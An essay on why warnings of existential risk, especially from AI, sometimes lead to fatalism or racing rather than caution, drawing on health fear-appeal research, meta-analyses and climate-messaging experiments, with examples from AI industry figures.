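# When warnings of existential risk lead to fatalism or racing instead of caution

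## Threat, efficacy and three responses to a warning

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a nuclear war whose survivors could never rebuild. Scientists have warned of such risks from nuclear weapons since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers and company heads now give similar warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), above all about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who give these warnings usually hope for caution, meaning that someone slows, restricts or checks development because of the danger. But some people who hear a warning conclude that they can do nothing, and others that they must build the technology before a rival does.

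Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has responded in both of these ways. In 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser later quoted him as saying that this "was futile" and that "nobody listened." Business Insider reported from the same interview that Musk now worried less about AI because he had become more fatalistic. In 2023 he launched an AI company, xAI. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, quoted his reasoning that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like cognitive abilities, seemed to be "going to happen", so he could "either be a spectator or a participant". Both times he saw little prospect of anyone stopping the technology, but he treated this as a reason to worry less in 2018 and as a reason to build it in 2023.

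### Terms from the study of fear

Much of the vocabulary for describing such responses comes from research on health campaigns. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to persuade people to act against it, such as a poster that pairs a photograph of a diseased lung with the number of a helpline for smokers. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), the communication scholar Kim Witte writes that a typical fear appeal has one part that establishes the threat and another that sets out feasible steps against it and argues that they work. Public messages about risk often lack the second part, and Witte thought this might be a key reason people react badly to them.

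Perceived threat combines how severe a person thinks a danger is with how likely they think it is to affect them. It can be low when the real danger is high. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 two US government bodies announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, yet the public barely responded, because people assumed their own homes had less radon than average and underestimated its harm.

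Efficacy comes in three forms. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action, and response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger. A swimmer who is sure she can remember her sunscreen has self-efficacy; if she also thinks that sunscreen prevents skin cancer, she has response efficacy. In politics, people often have self-efficacy without response efficacy. Almost anyone can sign a petition, but many signatories doubt that it will change anything. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger, as when the residents of a valley trust that together they can keep the flood wall in repair.

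Existential risks depend heavily on collective efficacy, since no private precaution protects a person from human extinction. This makes some terms from research on health warnings awkward to apply. Witte's extended parallel process model distinguishes danger control, in which people act to reduce the danger, from fear control, in which they reduce their fear through avoidance, denial or anger at the messenger. In the model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines which response they make. Witte counts angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as fear control. That may be right for some protesters, but only a company or a government can shut a reactor down, so pressing them to do it may be the most direct way for a neighbour to reduce the danger.

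Conversely, behaviour that looks like danger control may be fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of health messages to students, lists seeking information as a form of danger control. But in *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, a frightened contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can) described spending hours searching think-pieces and news reports for a sentence saying that most experts did not expect the worst. The contributor was seeking information, but mainly to feel calmer. Musk's remark that he worried less once he had become fatalistic may also describe fear control, since his change of attitude did not affect the danger.

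Racing means speeding up development, or cutting safety work, to reach a capability before a rival. A company is racing if it drops a month of testing because a competitor is about to release a similar product, but merely entering the market may not count. Perceived inevitability is the belief that a technology will be built whatever any one person, company or country does. Sam Altman expressed this belief about AI in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, some months before he and others founded OpenAI. In the email, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces, he asked whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, answered "almost definitely not", and suggested that someone other than Google should get there first.

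The same belief that gave Altman a reason to start something can also excuse passivity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, feared that employees would treat it as a reason to keep quiet. He asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

### Expecting the worst without giving up

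Fatalism is the belief that nothing one could do would change an outcome. People often confuse it with a high estimate of the danger, but *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), lists how probable extinction is and whether it is inevitable as separate questions.

Perceived threat and perceived efficacy are separate. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 90% and believes an international treaty would lower it to 60%, while another puts it at 10% and believes nothing anyone did would change it. Only the first person thinks action could reduce the risk, in this case by thirty percentage points. Fatalism depends on this difference between the risk someone expects if people act and the risk they expect if people do not. Someone may also believe that a treaty would work but that their own effort could not bring it any closer, which combines high collective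 efficacy with despair about their own influence.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, resembles the person at 90%. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* that Soares puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 50% and has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. Soares also said, "I don't think it's inevitable", and that he does everything he can to prevent it. His efforts have taken the form of campaigning. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he argued that the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence.

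His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky has used stronger language. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's aims match those of people. Kraus (2025) recalled the post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book that Yudkowsky and Soares had since written to persuade the public to stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky would have had little reason to write the book if he had truly concluded that nothing would help.

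Distress predicts how people will respond to a warning no better than a high estimate of the risk does. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), the Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson said that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry. Her account is evidence that her clients perceive a threat, but it doesn't show what they think they can do about it. One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the news to a terminal diagnosis and found that antidepressants helped. The same person moved to a career in AI, gave all their donations to reducing existential risk, and kept saving for retirement. Neither this contributor nor Soares, who has stopped saving, has given up.

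Inaction need not come from fatalism. Muehlhauser describes researchers who call an AI catastrophe plausible within decades but seem neither upset nor moved to do anything specific about it. They may think action is useless, or they may not believe the claim in the way people believe things that affect their plans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks that many people keep the information separate from the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk did not exist. Mowshowitz does not consider this the worst outcome, since it spares them despair, ruined finances and counterproductive attempts to help.

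Perceived inevitability also differs from fatalism, and the difference matters for racing. In 2023 Musk thought that AI was certain to arrive but that its consequences were still open. He said a spectator "can't do much to influence the outcome", which implies that a participant can. Anyone who builds AI to make it safer must believe both that nobody can prevent the technology and that it matters who builds it, so a complete fatalist would have no safety reason to build.

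### A hypothesis and its rivals

One hypothesis that would explain all three responses is that people who feel threatened take whatever action they believe is open to them. Under this hypothesis, people who see no such action withdraw, those who can build the technology and doubt that anyone can stop its development build it, and those who think restraint can work press for it.

The closest published work to this hypothesis is *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on AI governance that is theoretical by its own description. It proposes that when a threat seems extreme and the remedy unclear, people shift toward stewardship, symbolic gestures, excessive deference, rivalry or avoidance. This list is so broad that almost any conduct would fit. The hypothesis here is easier to refute because it ties each response to a position and a belief. It would be wrong if people who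 thought a technology could be stopped commonly raced to build it out of fear, or if frightened people who had the means to build it and believed no one could prevent it commonly held back.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of US opinion, found strong support for slowing down or banning some AI development, and more support for regulation among people who trusted the government's power to regulate. That trust is close to response efficacy, so the result fits the theory. But it is a correlation, and people who already want regulation may talk themselves into trusting the regulator. Support for regulation was also higher among people who distrusted AI companies, and people can distrust a company without having a view on whether the state can control it.

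The hypothesis can also become circular. If an observer infers that a founder thought AI was unstoppable from the fact that the founder built it, no case can count against the hypothesis. Evidence of the belief has to come from something other than the conduct, preferably something earlier. Altman's email is valuable because it was private and predates the company. However, he was proposing a project to a man known to fear AI, so he may have tailored the email to him.

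Several other explanations compete with the hypothesis, and more than one may hold in the same case.

- **Profit.** A company may build because the product will sell, and talk about danger because the talk makes the product sound powerful. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, coined the term "doom trolling" for AI companies that, as Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* quotes him, "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless". Musk gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reported. The hypothesis and the profit motive explain that equally well.

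- **Ambition.** Some people want to be the one who builds it. Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He "Resisted AI Too Long"* reports Musk's later statement that he had been "living in denial" and that it was now "game on", which suggests appetite more than dread. Hagy adds that Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 after his cofounders rejected his proposal to take control of it, so his fatalism later that year followed a lost contest as well as a failed campaign for regulation.

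- **National rivalry.** States sought military and economic advantage long before anyone warned of extinction, and would pursue a powerful technology without the warning. The two motives can mix. Altman wrote in February 2023 that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead could do so too.

- **Disbelief.** Someone who rejects the warning has no threat to respond to, much like the householders who ignored radon. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". A person with that view may do nothing, or build at full speed, without being fatalistic or afraid.

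- **Justification after the fact.** A founder may decide to build and only then find that safety requires it. Musk gave his speech about spectators and participants at the launch of xAI, when the decision was already behind him, so on its own it cannot show why he made it.

### Questions for each case

Five questions help to tell these explanations apart:

1. What did the warning claim would happen, how soon, and with what probability?
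2. Who heard it, and were they able to build the technology, regulate it, or only watch?
3. What action did it offer them, and did they think that the action would work?
4. What did they do?
5. What else could explain what they did, and would they have done it without the warning?

A warning can give one audience something to do and another nothing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's message gave the public nothing to act on, and mentioned a friend, an arts reporter, who had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. Coxon did ask something of researchers in AI laboratories, who could demand different conditions of work, but the arts reporter heard the same threat without being given any action to take.

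People may also want different information from what the authorities offer. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European governments reassured their citizens that their own reactors were safe. In a poll cited by Witte of people near two French nuclear sites, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity.

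The hardest question is what would have happened without the warning. A warning backfires when it has the opposite of its intended effect, compared with no warning at all, so a campaign that moves people only slightly in the right direction has not backfired. Experiments can measure this by leaving one group without the message. Historical cases have no such group, and the best substitute is evidence of what people were planning before they heard the warning.

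Cases in which a warning led to restraint are also essential. Warnings about nuclear weapons preceded arms-control agreements as well as arms build-ups, so fear alone cannot explain why some warnings lead to races. Anyone who studied only the warnings that ended in a race would find that all of them were frightening, and might conclude that fear was the cause. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* makes a similar comparison across American technologies. Congress regulated railways, electricity and nuclear power, although few legislators understood the engineering, and left internet platforms and financial derivatives much freer. The essay attributes the difference to visible harms, central points where the law could be applied, and lasting expert agencies, all of which made control seem workable. These are a handful of chosen examples, and of the regulated technologies only nuclear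 power raised fears of catastrophe on anything like the scale of extinction. They do suggest checking, in cases of restraint, whether the people who held back already believed that doing so could work. If they were as convinced as the racers that nobody could stop the technology, then perceived efficacy does not explain why the two groups acted differently.

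## Health campaigns: when fear changes behaviour

Researchers can vary how frightening a health warning is and what it tells people to do, then count how many people act. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) did this in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, where they encouraged Yale University students to get a shot against tetanus, a dangerous infection that enters the body through wounds. They gave some students a more frightening message than others. Regardless of which message they received, some students got only a general recommendation to get the shot, while others got a specific plan for doing so.

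*Beyond good intentions* (Rogers, Milkman and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on planning, reports that the students made the plan by looking through their weekly schedules and picking a time to stop at the health centre. They also got a list of the hours when shots were available and a campus map with the building highlighted. Of these students, 28% got the shot, compared with 3% of those who received only encouragement and information about how well the shots worked and where the campus offered them.

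Fear improved the students' opinion of the shot and strengthened their intentions to get it, but no more of them went to the health centre after the more frightening message than after the milder one. Some fear was still necessary, since a plan alone did not get students to act. Accounts of the experiment tend to report only half of this result. Rogers and colleagues leave out the levels of fear, while Stuteville's *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* (1970) cites the experiment as one in which stronger fear persuaded more students to get the shot.

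Both groups heard that the shot worked, so the gap between 28% and 3% does not test the effect of telling people that it works. The plan added something closer to scheduling help. Rogers and colleagues think that planning helps people mainly by making them remember and deal with practical obstacles in advance, and they note that it does nothing for people who have no intention of acting. The map would therefore have done little for a student who thought the shot was useless.

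Later trials of planning also found much smaller effects. *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* reports a trial with more than 3,000 employees of an American company, in which 33.1% of the control group got a flu shot. A prompt to write down a date and time raised this rate by 4.2 percentage points, while a prompt to write down only a date had no statistically significant effect. Everyone in the trial, including the control group, already knew the times and places of the clinics, whereas at Yale that information was part of the plan.

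A 1953 experiment by the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had suggested that fear could make health advice less effective. They gave Connecticut high-school students messages about dental hygiene, and the students who received the least frightening version followed the most advice. When the students later heard claims that the message was false, those who had received the mildest version were less easily swayed than those who had received the most frightening one.

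After two women died from a can of spoiled tuna in the early 1960s, Americans almost stopped buying tuna. Cigarette shipments fell by only 2.4% in 1964, the year of the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, and rose by 2.8% the next year. Stuteville's explanation was that fear works when people can remove a danger in a single act without giving up a habit they value. Tuna was easy to replace, but smokers, he thought, protected their habit by disputing the evidence, believing they were exceptions, or laughing at the danger. He admitted that these mechanisms were almost impossible to prove or disprove.

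### From protection motivation to the extended parallel process model

Howard Leventhal, who had led the tetanus study, introduced the distinction between danger control and fear control around 1970. Boster and Mongeau (1984) explain in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* that Leventhal did not specify which features of a message would trigger which process. His account could therefore fit any experimental result, and critics called it untestable.

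The psychologist Ronald Rogers was more precise. In his protection motivation theory of 1975, people judge how bad an event would be, how likely it is if they do nothing, and how well a recommended response would work. Their motivation to protect themselves is the product of the three judgements:

*protection motivation = severity × probability × efficacy*

Suppose each judgement runs from 0 to 1 and motivation is the product of all three. A student rates the severity of tetanus at 0.9 and her chance of catching it at 0.2. If she rates the effectiveness of the shot at 0.9, her motivation is about 0.16, and a message that doubles her estimate of the chance raises it to about 0.32. If she rates the effectiveness at 0.1, the same message raises her motivation only from about 0.02 to 0.04. If she thinks the shot is useless, her motivation stays at zero however frightened she is. On this theory,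 a warning has no effect on a fatalist but cannot backfire, because the product never falls below zero.

Efficacy in the 1975 version meant only response efficacy. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy and tested the revised theory on 153 student smokers. The students read material that varied in how effective it made quitting seem and how capable of quitting it made them feel. The theory also came to include reasons for doing nothing. *When information security depends on font size* describes a version in which severity, vulnerability and fear have to outweigh the rewards of carrying on as before, and the two kinds of efficacy have to outweigh the costs of the response. A smoker may accept everything in a leaflet about cancer and keep smoking because he enjoys it and dreads withdrawal.

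Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) combines Rogers's judgements with Leventhal's two processes and puts them in order. Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* illustrates it with a message that warns students about icy pavements and recommends ice cleats, spikes that fit over shoes. A reader first appraises the threat, asking whether a fall would be serious and whether it could happen to her. If she answers no to either question, she disregards the message. If she answers yes to both, she appraises the efficacy of the remedy, asking whether cleats would prevent a fall and whether she could get and use them. She moves into danger control if she judges efficacy to be high, and into fear control if she judges it to be low.

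| Student | Threat | Efficacy | Response according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Florida and could easily buy cleats | Low | High | Ignores the message |
| Lives in Florida and could not afford cleats | Low | Low | Ignores the message |
| Lives in Alaska, can afford cleats and expects them to work | High | High | Danger control: buys cleats |
| Lives in Alaska and cannot afford cleats | High | Low | Fear control: avoids thinking about the ice, or decides that the university is exaggerating |

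The price of cleats makes no difference to the students in Florida, who never get as far as considering the remedy, but it decides the outcome in Alaska. If an Alaskan cannot afford cleats, Rogers's theory predicts that a more gruesome message would not change her motivation, whereas Witte's model predicts that it could drive her further into avoidance or denial, which Witte calls fear control. The message might not visibly backfire. If she puts it out of her mind, she will do what she would have done without it, and a researcher who counted cleats could not distinguish her fear control from indifference.

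### What the pooled experiments found

Meta-analyses combine many experiments and usually report the average effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. At a *d* of 0.3, the average person who saw the frightening message scores higher than about 62% of the comparison group. Witte and Allen concluded in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000) that behaviour changed most when strong fear was combined with high efficacy, the belief that one can take the recommended action and that it will work. They also concluded that fear appeals provoked defensive avoidance.

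Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) thought that flawed methods explained much of the confusion in the field. In *Threatening communication*, they therefore included only studies that measured what people did and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that every combination of high and low occurred. Only six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). With so few studies, one or two unusual results could shift these findings considerably.

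Two years later, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues used much broader criteria in *Appealing to Fear*, including any experiment that varied how much fear a message depicted and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. From 430 candidate articles they kept 127, which supplied 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals worked on average (*d* = 0.29). Messages with a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43) than messages without one (0.21), but both effects were positive, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They concluded that efficacy statements strengthen a fear appeal, and rejected the stronger claim that a fear appeal without one does harm.

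The two results conflict less than they appear to. Tannenbaum and colleagues classified messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement, which is a poor measure of what readers believed. Most people already know that seat belts and condoms work, so a leaflet that leaves this out may still reach readers with high response efficacy. The *d* of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement therefore does not show that fear persuades people who believe nothing would help. Peters and colleagues instead looked at experiments in which researchers made efficacy high for some people and low for others.

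Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample. They got similar results when they analysed the three separately, but behaviour was harder to change in some conditions. Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour may have been zero. The tetanus study had shown the same gap between what students intended and what they did. A review of research up to 2024, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that experiment, also about tetanus, a flipchart designed to frighten people led to no more vaccinations than one that was not.

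Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, probably explains little of the disagreement. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether small studies reported suspiciously large effects and found no sign of it, although only 9% of their articles were unpublished. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used a statistical model to correct for missing results, and their estimate barely changed. However, the two meta-analyses are not independent, because they share an author, Dolores Albarracín, and the later one added only 15 new comparisons to those it took from the earlier one.

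Bigsby and Albarracín excluded studies that measured only attitudes and separated two kinds of efficacy that earlier work had combined: response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (whether people can carry it out). Across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31. The effect was larger when messages included information about response efficacy (0.35, against 0.18 without it). Information about self-efficacy made no clear difference. In a smaller set of 19 comparisons, where researchers had varied efficacy within a frightening message, adding efficacy information had a large effect (0.79). Information about response efficacy alone had about as large an effect as both kinds together.

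Self-efficacy may still matter. Only one of the 84 manuscripts varied it separately, and people already knew they could do many of the actions. Telling someone that she can book a vaccination, for example, gives her no new information if she never doubted it.

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at messages that cast doubt on the remedy, such as an HIV warning that said people could become infected even with a condom. These come closer than anything else in the health literature to a warning that nothing will help. Across 17 comparisons with 1,311 people, the frightening message still moved people slightly in the recommended direction on average. Messages that also cast doubt on people's ability to carry out the remedy were even rarer and did not reliably backfire. Few of the experiments reported whether readers had believed the discouraging part.

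These results fit Rogers's prediction that fear does not change the behaviour of people who see no effective response better than the prediction that it makes them behave worse. But they do not rule out backfires. Where a study had no group without a message, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the frightening message with a neutral or milder one, and that comparison would not show harm caused by both strong and mild warnings. An average can also hide large differences. In one pair of samples in their data, the frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (*d* = −0.01) and a very large one when it was high (0.81).

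Some fear appeals have also backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Specialists still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published responses to a 2018 critique in which Peters, Ruiter, Kok and others argued that fear appeals work only in rare cases.

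Even if some fear helps, adding more may not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had tested at least three levels of fear, and the highest level did no better or worse than the middle one (*d* = −0.05). One extreme value, −2.58, comes from previously vaccinated people in Leventhal's 1965 work, which is odd because the original abstract reports no effect of fear level on action. Removing it moves the simple average of the samples from about −0.06 to about 0.06, so the conclusion doesn't change. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer studies that follow the same person through different levels of fear. In these studies, persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls, a pattern that comparisons between groups can hide.

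A 2025 study, *COVID-19 vaccinations among German university students*, also suggests that a little fear can be enough to change behaviour. Nearly all students who reported even low fear of the disease were vaccinated. Among those with two doses, 80% of the slightly fearful got more, compared with 60% of those with no fear. The researchers measured fear after the students had decided about vaccination, so they could not establish that fear caused the decision. They also did not vary efficacy, so the study is a weak test of Witte's model.

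### Messages that mention death

Terror management theory makes separate predictions about warnings of death, which include warnings of extinction. It holds that reminders of mortality produce anxiety, which people fend off first by disputing the information and later by bolstering their self-esteem. A fear appeal that mentions death should therefore work better when it recommends something that makes people feel good about themselves, such as getting fit, and worse when it asks them to give up something that does, such as a suntan. It should also work better after a delay, once people have stopped disputing it.

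Tannenbaum and colleagues collected 248 samples, 89 of which involved messages that mentioned death. None of the theory's predictions held up. Messages that asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem had a slightly negative average effect when they mentioned death (−0.11, 18 samples) and a positive one when they didn't (0.48, 6 samples), but the samples were few and the uncertainty was too wide to establish a difference.

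By contrast, *Fear and Death* (2013), a conference paper that pooled 80 studies, found that efficacy made frightening messages more persuasive when the threat of death was explicit, and that implicit threats of death backfired when efficacy was low. Tannenbaum and colleagues could easily have missed this because they recorded only whether the word "death" appeared, so they would have misclassified a message that hinted at death without naming it. Even so, the reported backfire involved implicit threats, and warnings about human extinction are usually explicit.

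### From a tetanus shot to an existential risk

Health experiments mostly concern actions that people can take themselves and that are known to work. A doctor can truthfully tell a student that a tetanus shot will protect her, but nobody can be as confident that a treaty on AI would hold, or that a letter to a legislator would help bring one about. Yet Bigsby and Albarracín found that information about response efficacy, or how well the recommended action works, helped most. A campaigner against an existential risk may therefore be unable to offer the most useful part of a fear appeal without promising a remedy that might fail.

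Other people's choices add a further uncertainty. In Rogers's formula, the efficacy of signing a petition would be the chance that one more signature brings about a treaty, multiplied by how far the treaty would reduce the danger. That chance is tiny, so the formula predicts almost no motivation, however severe the threat. But people join collective efforts that their own contribution almost never decides. In a trial by Todd Rogers and David Nickerson during the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, 42.9% of people who received no phone call voted. An ordinary reminder call raised turnout by 2.0 percentage points, and a call that also asked when and how people would get to the polls raised it by 4.1. Duty, habit or a belief in what a group can do must motivate many of these voters, and the formula leaves out all three. The calls did not try to frighten anyone, so the trial does not show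 how fear would combine with such motives.

The pooled data offer weak evidence that fear does less for shared dangers. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, the average effect was 0.52 for messages about vaccines, other diseases and weight, and 0.55 for cancer, but only 0.06 for the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for a category that combined the environment with social issues, but with a wide margin of error. The environmental messages may have differed from the medical ones in many other ways, and experiments on climate messages test the point more directly.

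Existential risks also differ from health risks in scale and in how long people have to keep acting. Kenneth Higbee suggested in 1970 that the more severe a threatened outcome is, the less likely people think it is. If so, a warning of extinction might make the outcome seem as severe as possible but also less likely, which could leave the perceived threat no higher than before. Political campaigning also takes years, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about half the effect on repeated behaviour (0.21) that they had on one-time acts (0.43). Private purchases are easier to prompt. Stuteville notes that many Americans bought expensive fallout shelters during the missile confrontation with the Soviet Union in 1962, and that almost nobody did afterwards. The shelters gave frightened families a way to act, but didn't make nuclear war less likely.

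Above all, the people in these experiments could accept the advice or ignore it, but they could not respond by building the thing that endangered them. The head of an AI company, unlike a frightened smoker, can believe that he could protect himself by building a safer version of the threat before a competitor builds a deadlier one. He may be quite confident both that this would work and that he can do it. Under Witte's model, his response would count as danger control, even if it increased the danger to everyone else.

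## Climate messages: alarm, sharing and the belief that it is too late

People can't protect themselves from climate change on their own, because effective remedies, such as carbon taxes and cleaner power grids, depend on governments and millions of other people. Climate change therefore resembles an existential risk more closely than the diseases in most health experiments do. Researchers have long argued about whether alarming messages lead people to fight climate change, deny it or give up.

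### The early case against alarm

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) drew on two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention but generally did little to make them feel personally engaged, and images connected to everyday concerns did better. However, people can feel engaged without acting, as the tetanus experiment at Yale had shown.

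*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) suggested that alarming messages could make people less willing to act on global warming. Many people believe that the world is just, orderly and stable, and a disaster that strikes people who did nothing to cause it contradicts that belief. They can keep the belief by denying or discounting global warming.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." They then read a news article about global warming, which began with the same facts from the United Nations' climate panel for everyone. For half the participants, the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half it ended with possible solutions, such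 as technology to cut carbon emissions. Among participants whose answers showed a strong belief in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism about climate change and the hopeful one reduced it. The endings did not have these effects on participants whose belief in a just world was weak.

The second experiment tried to change the belief itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences before answering questions about climate change. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". The results again supported the theory.

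With about 22 people in each group, though, the second experiment had a good chance of detecting only very large effects, of roughly *d* = 0.85 or more. The average effect of fear appeals in the health experiments was about a third of that. In the first experiment, the two endings differed both in how bleak they were and in whether they offered a remedy, so the apocalyptic ending may have done harm because it left readers with nothing to do. The experiment also had no control group that read about something else, so it could not show that the apocalyptic ending backfired.

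Feinberg and Willer later wrote, with two co-authors, that their own 2011 experiments had too few participants and that public opinion had since shifted (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, 2021). They proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 people. The 2011 experiments are too small to establish the effect on their own.

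A classroom experiment, *Fear emotion reduces reported mitigation behavior in adolescents*, compared students who only heard a lecture on climate change with others who also watched frightening or hopeful video clips. After the lecture alone, students reported doing more to reduce emissions. Those who also watched the frightening clips reported doing less than the lecture-only group. The hopeful clips had no significant effect on reported behaviour, and the students who watched them learned less.

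### The 63-country test

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested alarm against ten other approaches in 63 countries. They randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of eleven interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Researchers around the world, including some who led the study, proposed the interventions, each of which had to average about five minutes or less.

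The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated four statements about the reality and danger of climate change, rated nine policies ranging from carbon taxes to forest protection, and said whether they would share a climate message on social media. They could also earn real trees by searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time.

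In the "negative emotion" intervention, people rated their feelings about climate change before and after reading a gloomy text with pictures. The text warned that readers who worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The passages the researchers quote describe dangers without offering a remedy, but they do not claim that it is too late to act.

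| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy text, compared with the control group | Best result, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | No clear effect | Making climate change feel closer: +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | No clear effect on average | Writing a letter to a future generation: +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a message | +12.1% | The gloomy text itself |
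| Trees planted (0–8) | Fewer trees | No intervention did better than the control group |

The most effective intervention for belief described recent disasters in the participant's own region and asked people to write about how climate change would affect them and their families. For Americans, the disasters included two hurricanes that had killed 232 people. Describing harm can therefore strengthen belief. The best intervention for policy support asked people to tell a child, in a letter the child would read as an adult in 2055, what they had done and wanted to do for the planet. Unlike the gloomy text, this drew attention to their own capacity to act.

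Even the largest effects on belief and policy support were small. Belief already averaged 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for many participants' scores to rise.

The gloomy text's lack of effect on belief counts against a general version of Feinberg and Willer's claim. It does not refute their narrower claim about people who believe strongly in a just world, because the researchers did not measure that belief. The text did reduce support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. The researchers had to estimate initial belief from answers given after the intervention, and relatively few participants were that sceptical.

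Results for single countries are much less reliable. Norwegian SciTech News' *Gloom and doom warnings about climate change do not work* reports that all eleven interventions made Norwegians less willing to share the message, the opposite of the global pattern. The study included 997 Norwegians, or about 83 per group, and the sharing analysis left out anyone who did not use social media. Every intervention was also compared with the same small control group, so if that group happened to include unusually many people who liked sharing, all eleven would appear to reduce sharing. The finding that a message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania calls for the same caution, because each group there had only about 34 people.

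### Why sharing rose and tree planting fell

One interpretation is that gloom makes people talk about a problem but discourages them from working on it. Jay Van Bavel, one of the researchers, and the psychologist Dominic Packer wrote in Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024) that critics were right to worry that gloom "can demoralize the public into inaction". They noted that the consensus message did better than the gloomy text on every outcome except sharing.

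The tree results are weak evidence of demoralisation, because interventions with little connection to despair, including the letter to a future generation and a friendly appeal to work together, also reduced tree planting. The interventions that reduced it were the ones that took the longest. Participants had signed up for a study of about 15 minutes, and the tree task came near the end, so people who had spent several minutes writing a letter had less time or patience to search through numbers. By contrast, the consensus message was a single sentence and a pie chart.

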